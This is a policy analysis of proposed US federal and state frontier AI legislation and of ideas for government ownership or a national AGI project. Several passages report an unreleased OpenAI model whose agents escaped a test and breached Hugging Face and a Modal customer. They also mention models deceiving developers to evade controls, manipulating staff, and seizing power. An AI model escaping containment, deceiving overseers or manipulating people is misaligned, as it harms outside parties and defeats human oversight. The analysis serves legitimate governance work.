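California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

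*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" that SB 53 is meant to ease. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, harm may occur first. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that officials can check it and write better rules later.

SB 53 is a sensible start for a state that has little experience testing models. But California can do much more about a company that breaks its published promises than about one that promised too little. The maximum penalty is also tiny for a large developer. Anthropic raised more than 100,000 times that amount when it listed its shares. SB 53 also gives officials no power to stop a model, which is why the governor's expert panel recommended an emergency shutdown power in November.

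New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. Tam says the audits begin in 2028 and calls them compliance audits, so they will probably show more about whether a company met its obligations than about whether its models are safe.

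### Private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers against a safety standard. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, made the best-known case for such bodies in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that a government agency would struggle to keep up with the technology, and that relying on lawsuits would produce unpredictable rules, made by judges and juries after the harm was done. He thought private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards quickly.

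Under Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses the private bodies, which write technical standards and audit each developer about once a year. Participation is voluntary. Developers that earn a certificate are protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Suppose a criminal uses the imaginary model Heron to empty a hospital's bank account. If Heron's maker has a certificate, the hospital can't sue the maker and has to pursue the criminal, whom it may never find. The scheme moves some of the remaining risk from the developer to the victims, so a weak standard would expose them to more harm and still stop them from suing the developer. Ball now works at OpenAI, as Ziosi's list of advisers shows, but he published the scheme before he joined.

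The 2025 version of California's SB 813 called for the state attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, after reviewing each body's plan for limiting risk and its independence from the AI industry. Certification would give a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation if it ignored its own plan, lost its independence, or certified a model that then caused significant harm.

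In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce license and supervise verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. The draft is more explicit about payment, allowing developers to pay their evaluators directly if the fee does not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft.

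### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the most lenient verifier may win the most business. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could try another agency if they disliked the rating.

Ball and the drafters of these measures rely mainly on the threat of removal. A verifier that approves everything may attract clients, but it risks its licence, and under the 2025 version of SB 813 it could have lost that licence over a single harmful model. A sensible developer would also hesitate to depend on a certificate from a body that the government might soon close. Anthropic's rule on fees prevents the crudest form of bribery, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of another contract. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability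 Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would review the verifiers' independence every year, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

These safeguards are real, but regulators may find it hard to carry out a threat to close a verifier, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. If there were only three competent verifiers and a regulator closed one, its clients would all need a new one at once, and the other two might lack the staff to take them on. The regulator could easily settle for a private warning instead.

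Letting officials assign verifiers to companies, as the California panel suggested, would deal with the problem more directly, as would having only one private regulator. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from July that the Trump administration was considering a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it, so brokers cannot choose a more lenient regulator. A single regulator would, however, leave the industry with only one body to capture.

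### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. The draft would have pre-empted, or overridden, many state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos.

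On 23 July they introduced the section on frontier models as a separate bill, with two more members from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report serious incidents and submit to outside verification. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this power extends to a model's development and internal use, so officials could act before its release.

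The office that would do most of this work has a weak legal basis. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, yet gives that official 180 days to write the main rules. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary. An under secretary who gave the secretary unwelcome news would lack the protection against dismissal that members of the Atomic Energy Commission had.

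The bill also excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). There are practical reasons for this, since a commerce official should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. But the Pentagon also said it wanted Claude only for lawful uses. A regulator with this mandate could protect the public from a company's model but have little authority over the government's use of the same model.

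Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation and would still have displaced state safeguards. Trahan answered the second objection in November with a revised version that would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico also reported that she was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

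Trahan seems to have lost Obernolte as a partner because of the revision. He had not formally joined the new bill by 4 December, although she said they were still talking. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A verifier would have to use a standard from another source.

### Licensing before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act as the new session approached. It would forbid the release of an advanced model until a new regulator in the Commerce Department had approved it. Independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues compare this with the current White House review, which has worked as an approval requirement for some companies although no law requires approval.

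Licensing was once less controversial among developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. In October Schiff said that the industry had "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself, because a company that spends time on safety may fall behind one that doesn't, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A licence requirement puts every American developer under the same delay, but it does not delay a Chinese developer that publishes its weights abroad.

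A statute would at least improve on the present arrangement by putting the power in public law. But with a licensing office, large companies with experienced lawyers could wait two weeks while a start-up waits six months. De Mooy's suggestions for the White House review, such as fixed time limits and written reasons, would be just as useful here.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and before they released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal of the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards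 and Technology would lead model testing.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills, partly because it deals with the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

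A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because an on-site evaluator could check how much computing power a training run used. Growth in capabilities is harder to measure, and Britain's AISI has already had to revise its estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing. However, a developer that reached the computing limit could still improve its models with better techniques.

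CAISI receives about $10 million a year, which would not pay for experienced engineers to work as evaluators in several frontier companies at once. If Congress assigned these duties without funding them, the evaluators might depend on the companies to explain their own models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until Congress has created a federal safety agency. According to Crowell & Moring, the proposal's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Existing models can already do both to some extent, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model must meet.

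### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Narrower than the other bills, it would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill with the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier.

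The bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the department. Officials could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

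The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts new products. An extremely capable system released in November might have earned little by the end of the year. The bill's most useful part is probably its requirement to keep a working off switch, which is much like the one the California panel proposed.

### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a framework called the National AI Charter Act, which would regulate AI companies as well as their models. She has not yet introduced it as a bill. Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would have to approve charters for smaller ones. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

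Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed federal charters would require each company to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each company would also need an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. No company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

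The three new directors would hear about problems early, which OpenAI's old board apparently did not. But they would not control the company, because on a board of seven, like Anthropic's, the other four could outvote them. The union's representative and the safety specialist might also disagree, for example about a delay that would make a model safer but could lead to job losses.

The framework takes bank regulation as its model, but today's national banks get their charters from an agency. The Second Bank of the United States is a closer precedent because Congress itself chartered it, for 20 years. In 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter and made the bank an issue in his re-election campaign. A vote in Congress every ten years gives the public a say over a powerful company, but it also lets politicians reward friends and punish critics.

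### The proposals compared

The main differences between the five proposals are in who examines the models and what officials can stop.

| Proposal | Regulator | Covered | Who examines models | Stop power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New office in the Commerce Department | The largest developers' frontier models | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders against a dangerous model |
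| MONITOR Act | New office in the Commerce Department | Advanced models | Private verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department, with CAISI | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocking of a release; emergency halts; limits on pace |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Systems above the cost and revenue thresholds | The companies, which report incidents | Slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
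| National AI Charter framework | National AI Charter Authority; Congress for the largest companies | "AI companies", which the framework does not define | Government test facilities and certified non-profits | Approval of high-risk systems; shutdown by inspectors |

The proposed penalties vary a lot. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could owe up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two months of defiance would cost about $1.2 billion, close to the largest fine the European Commission could impose on a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The SAFE draft relies partly on lawsuits, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is nearly the opposite of Ball's bargain. Jayapal's framework includes civil penalties and orders to break up companies that use their dominance to suppress competitors.

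A company that received an order could normally challenge it in court. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside a federal agency's final order if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Most export-control decisions are exempt from that kind of review, so a developer might have a better chance in court under these bills than Anthropic had in June.

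Court review usually starts after an order has taken effect, though a judge may suspend the order during the review. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge first. It would also bar any other federal agency from halting a model on its own, whereas Rasser's proposal let officials keep their older powers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause because it received two such orders in a year, but the clause would be useful in any of the bills.

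The bills would also take effect on different schedules. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, and the July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its main rules. The SAFE draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately but delay most of its other measures for 18 months. If AI hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double nearly four times before those measures began.

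### A breach during a test

The July breach of Hugging Face is a useful test case for the bills because it involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI's agents also reached a customer of Modal, another technology firm, according to Lau and colleagues' July roundup.

Under California's SB 53, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but not if it happens during an evaluation.

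Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm. Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act also lists "loss of control" without mentioning injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours. OpenAI itself discovered the breach on 20 July, so the report would have been due by about 23 July. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the breach injured nobody and the commerce secretary would have had to show that the same model was about to do something far worse.

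Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, sought to address the problem more directly by adding language on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, had already cited the escaped model as a reason for the bill.

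The MONITOR Act's main power would not have applied, because OpenAI had not asked to release the model. A licensing office might have learned of the breach when the company eventually sought a license.

The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the incident, for two reasons. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The testing exclusion makes sense because companies would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. But it should distinguish between attacks on simulated companies and attacks on real ones. Lieu could fix this by ending the exclusion once a test affects an outsider.

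The SAFE draft fits the case best. Under it, evaluators working at OpenAI might have questioned how well the test was isolated or noticed the unusual traffic, and Hugging Face could have sued over the damage. The draft's rule about testing before internal use would help less, because someone still has to run the dangerous test. Government evaluators can also make mistakes, as AISI did in its own tests that month.

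Under Jayapal's framework, a high-risk system would have to be proven safe in an isolated government facility before release. This test might then have taken place somewhere more secure, unless OpenAI had first run a similar one itself. Inspectors could also have ordered a shutdown, but the attack was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Rules on isolation and live monitoring would help more with this kind of accident than a power to stop the model afterwards.

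### Committees in Congress

Even a well-designed regulator needs supervision from Congress, where many committees currently share responsibility for AI. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), as many as eight House committees could have claimed Obernolte and Trahan's June draft if they had introduced it as one bill. They divided it into separate bills instead. The House Science Committee approved most of the package in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

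The choice of regulator also affects which committee gets a bill. FRONTIER would create an office in the Commerce Department, so it went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which shares the work with the Science Committee. The Kill Switch Act relies on the Department of Homeland Security, so it went to the Homeland Security Committee. A committee that gives a new power to a department under its jurisdiction will usually oversee that power for years, which makes it reluctant to accept a rival bill.

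A single committee for AI would reduce this problem. Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats expect to make speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject. Semafor reported that by November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with members from both chambers. He lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup.

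The precedent for a joint committee is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled all atomic legislation as well as oversight. Most select and joint committees can only investigate and recommend, and existing chairs would probably accept a new committee more readily if it had the same limits. It could still question officials in secret about the White House review and hire engineers to assess their answers. Control over legislation would give it more power over the regulator, but it might come to favour the programmes it supervised, as the atomic committee did.

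More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. They intend to help write bills and to assess accidents quickly through their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is a voluntary group, so it cannot compel testimony or force a company to hand over documents.

Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed a commission to recommend ways to help workers as AI changes the job market. It would cover a subject the Super Intelligence Force has left to the Labor Department, but it would not supervise models. Much of the Senate's work on a regulator is likely to pass through the Commerce Committee. In October, its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published a framework of six principles in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).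 She wants developers to promptly report losses of control and dangerous hacking abilities.

### The votes needed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. From January, they will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, to at least 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. If they vote together, they will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

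Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so supporters of an oversight bill have to plan for a veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, plus one more for every Democrat who voted against the override.

Those numbers would be difficult to reach, but not impossible. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. But that vote was procedural, the subject was popular, and no one had yet had to defy the president over it. Frontier regulation has less support so far. Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE draft. Three of the six original sponsors of FRONTIER were Republicans, but at that point the bill still overrode state laws.

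Pre-emption, or overriding state laws, is the obvious concession to offer for more votes. AI companies dislike following different rules in each state, and Obernolte wanted a national standard from the beginning. None of the three Commerce Department bills now overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. This pleases Democrats who want to keep SB 53 and SB 315, but it gives Republicans less reason to join. A compromise might override state laws on audits and incident reports only after the federal regulator had started work, so that neither requirement would lapse.

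Supporters could also attach a bill to legislation that the president wants to sign. Members of both parties are already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but Republicans control both chambers until then and the bill has not left committee.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. If those states copy California's or Illinois's laws, developers will have more laws to follow and a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single federal law.

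## Proposals for government ownership or a government-run AI project

Even the strictest bills in Congress would let private companies keep their frontier models. Other proposals would give the government shares in AI companies, a veto over some of their decisions, or a laboratory of its own. Most of these proposals are still outlines, and how much control they would give the government depends little on how much it would own.

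### Soft nationalisation

The US government has about thirteen kinds of lever for soft nationalisation (control without ownership), and it can use most of them gently or harshly.

| Lever | Gentle form | Harsh form | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring | Permanent officials inside the company | CAISI's tests; the White House review |
| Management | Official advisers | Government choice of executives | None known |
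| Joint work | Contracts | Merger of laboratories into an agency | Pentagon contracts |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on them | A reporting rule of 2023, since revoked |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | The government as sole distributor | The June 2026 order to Anthropic; approval of GPT-5.6's first customers |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | Official approval of each use | No general federal rule |
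| Computing power | Reports from data centres | State ownership of them | Export controls on chips |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers | Clearances for classified work |
| Research | Limits on sharing it abroad | State ownership of the results | An export rule on weights, rescinded in 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory standards and audits | Voluntary sharing of software flaws |
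| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in federal hands | Promises under the Accord |
| Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | Stakes in chip and quantum computing companies |
| Profits | A special tax | A cap on investors' returns | A charge on some chips sold to China |

The government has mostly used the milder forms of state control. It went furthest in the summer of 2026, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but both models later went on general sale, so such control can also shrink.

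Some of these measures barely count as nationalisation. Most industries have government contracts and inspections, and people don't call car makers nationalised just because officials crash-test their cars. The term fits better when the government chooses a company's customers or its chief executive.

A full takeover is less likely. Since the 1980s American officials have generally believed that private competition produces better technology than a state monopoly, and a takeover could leave the country with one laboratory instead of several. Some of the best AI teams also belong to much larger companies. Google has built its models into its search engine and office software, so the government would have to buy a company worth trillions of dollars or split it up, and shareholders would fight either plan in court. A government worried about national security can usually get what it wants through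 smaller measures, such as ordering a company to guard its weights better.

The ideological objection to government ownership has weakened, since a Republican administration now buys shares in technology companies. Separating AI from the rest of the business is also easier at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little else, although both companies have become very expensive to buy.

### Shares without control

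The government's stake in Intel is the usual model for buying into an AI company. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, reports that the government got 10 per cent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion in August 2025. It paid with federal awards that Intel had won but not yet received, in effect turning a subsidy into an investment. The government took no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got an option to buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, which discourages Intel from selling that business.

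In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies for work on quantum computing, again in return for shares. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries is reportedly 1 per cent (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes early talks in which Sam Altman suggested giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. Under the plan, each leading American developer would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

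A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the same stake worth about $70 billion, or roughly $200 for every American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each person would receive about $10 from the OpenAI stake.

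An ordinary shareholder with 5 per cent receives a share of any dividends, votes on mergers and some other major decisions, and can ask to inspect certain company records. But the government could not use such a stake to elect any of OpenAI's directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. Nor would the stake give it the weights, the test logs or any say in a model's release. Its most useful right might be to sue the directors over how they balance profit and the public benefit, for which a shareholder needs 2 per cent of the shares in an unlisted company. A donor could ask the government to give up that right, as Intel's deal limited the government's votes.

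Officials have also disagreed about who should hold the shares. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, which cites Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a state-owned sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects control, because a single fund could vote its shares as a block, while shares in millions of children's accounts would go unvoted unless somebody voted on the children's behalf.

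### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thinks 5 per cent is far too little. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released in June 2026, would put a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI so that the tax fell only on the AI part. The bill also has rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax and bans using the fund for bailouts.

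A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary quoted in Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The list would make it harder for a president to fill the commission with loyalists.

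A shareholder with half the votes can block a proposal but can't pass one if all the other shareholders oppose it. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*, published before the bill, reported that the government would also get equal representation on each board. If the two halves of a board disagreed about releasing a model, the outcome would depend on whether managers needed the board's permission to release it.

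Existing company charters could weaken the commission further. At Anthropic, the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. A fund with half of the remaining shares would have just under 25 per cent of the vote, if the other votes were spread evenly over those shares. It would also have no vote on the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust. Congress would have to override arrangements like these to give the commission the influence Sanders wants.

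Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. This is consistent with a payout of 5 per cent, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. The money would be hard to raise because the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders expects to use dividends, though he admits that many AI companies make no profit. Because other investors would own the other half of the shares, the companies would have to pay around $700 billion a year in total dividends, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 index paid in 2024.

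TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. Critics point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, caps its stake in any listed company at 10 per cent. That limit suits a fund meant mainly to earn returns better than one meant to direct the company.

### Golden shares

A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. British governments kept such shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s. The US government got one in June 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. The share has no claim on profits, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or production abroad, change its name, or close certain plants early. The president can also appoint a director.

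That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly threatened to veto it.

A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the sale of the business, the transfer of weights abroad and the release of any model that failed a government test. If an imaginary model called Heron failed the test, its maker would need permission to release it but could run the rest of the business as it liked. The share would give officials more control over Heron than owning a tenth of the stock would, at almost no cost. But they would also need a right to see the test results, or they would be deciding without knowing what Heron can do.

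| Holding | Money | Votes and directors | Say over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake like the one in Intel | Any dividends, and gains if the shares rise | Votes mostly with the board; no director | None |
| OpenAI's suggested 5 per cent | The same, for the public | Terms not settled; no directors under the present charter | None |
| Sanders's 50 per cent | The same, for the public | Up to half the votes; reportedly half the board | A block, if the decision comes to a vote |
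| Golden share | None | A veto over listed decisions; sometimes a director | A veto, if release is on the list |

### A national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, it did not ask the government to take over the laboratories.

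Congress has not created that programme. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and also compared to the Manhattan Project. It combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research in fields such as nuclear energy and materials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part, but they remain separate companies and continue to build their own models.

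Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers a fuller design in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should take direct control of AGI development, but describes how it could run such a project more safely. Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the work.

Congress would create the board by statute. Appointments could follow those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding.

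The project's engineers would need approval from a supermajority of the board before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model for their own work, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, they would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If they could not make one, the work would stop.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by asking one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the project's risk and compliance teams within an hour, and the board would be told of any credible threat within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets workers stop a production line. A saboteur could abuse the power, but a single short halt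 would do limited damage. The president could also order a halt. After a halt prompted by staff concerns, the board would make the final decision on whether to resume training.

Hastings-Woodhouse also details how problems would be reported. Engineers would report every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a given list. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous and have someone else argue their case before a panel. A special inspector general might audit the project. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe but would not be responsible for preventing it, so its members would have less reason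 to play down the danger.

The board would rule only on technical safety, and others would decide how the government used the models. That division would be hard to maintain, because a board member who fears that China is ahead may accept a weaker safety case. To reduce that pressure, an intelligence office separate from the engineers would estimate China's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify when a president could dismiss a board member. Members of the former Atomic Energy Commission were protected against dismissal, and without that protection a president might soon get around the board's binding votes by replacing its members.

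She says less about keeping the models secure. The data centres would be air-gapped, or physically cut off from outside networks, and officials would prepare for the theft of weights and for insiders trying to seize power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains what protection against a foreign state could involve. RAND has defined five levels of security, and in 2024 no AI company had reached the third, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At the highest levels, staff might need American citizenship and permission to travel abroad. They might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and answer questions about their debts and sex lives. These measures would probably slow research, cause resignations and make hiring harder.

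A national project would have to do several difficult things at once, including staying ahead of other countries, keeping advanced models away from terrorists, avoiding war, and preventing both the AI systems and the officials from taking power (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). Barnett and Scher would prefer governments to build the means to halt AI development, and they ask how a national project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. The board's checkpoints are one way to do this, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that, with the safety science available, following them would delay AGI. This is the main political weakness of her design, because a Congress that paid for such a project would probably do so to win a race.

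### A project shared with allies

The United States could also build frontier models with its allies and private companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* names Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as France and the Netherlands, as likely partners. The project would resemble the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which one main contractor builds a combat aircraft with suppliers from several countries.

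Allies would contribute money and resources that America lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. The partners would start by ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build a bigger cluster, much as CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, built successive particle accelerators.

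Later, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the project first, or only to the project. Private developers could join it, build smaller models, or wait until the project had finished with the chips. The lack of hardware would keep them from the frontier without a legal ban.

The project could keep the finished model's weights and let users in member countries access the model over a network, or it could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would run the model locally under inspection. The first arrangement is safer against theft, but the second gives allies a model that Washington cannot switch off remotely. Allied governments have good reason to care about this difference after the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers without warning.

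There are several ways to share out decisions:

- Every member must agree. One country could then block the project.
- Each country has one vote. The United States might pay most of the bill and still lose.
- Votes depend partly on contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. If money alone decided, a country that paid 60 per cent could win any simple majority vote by itself.

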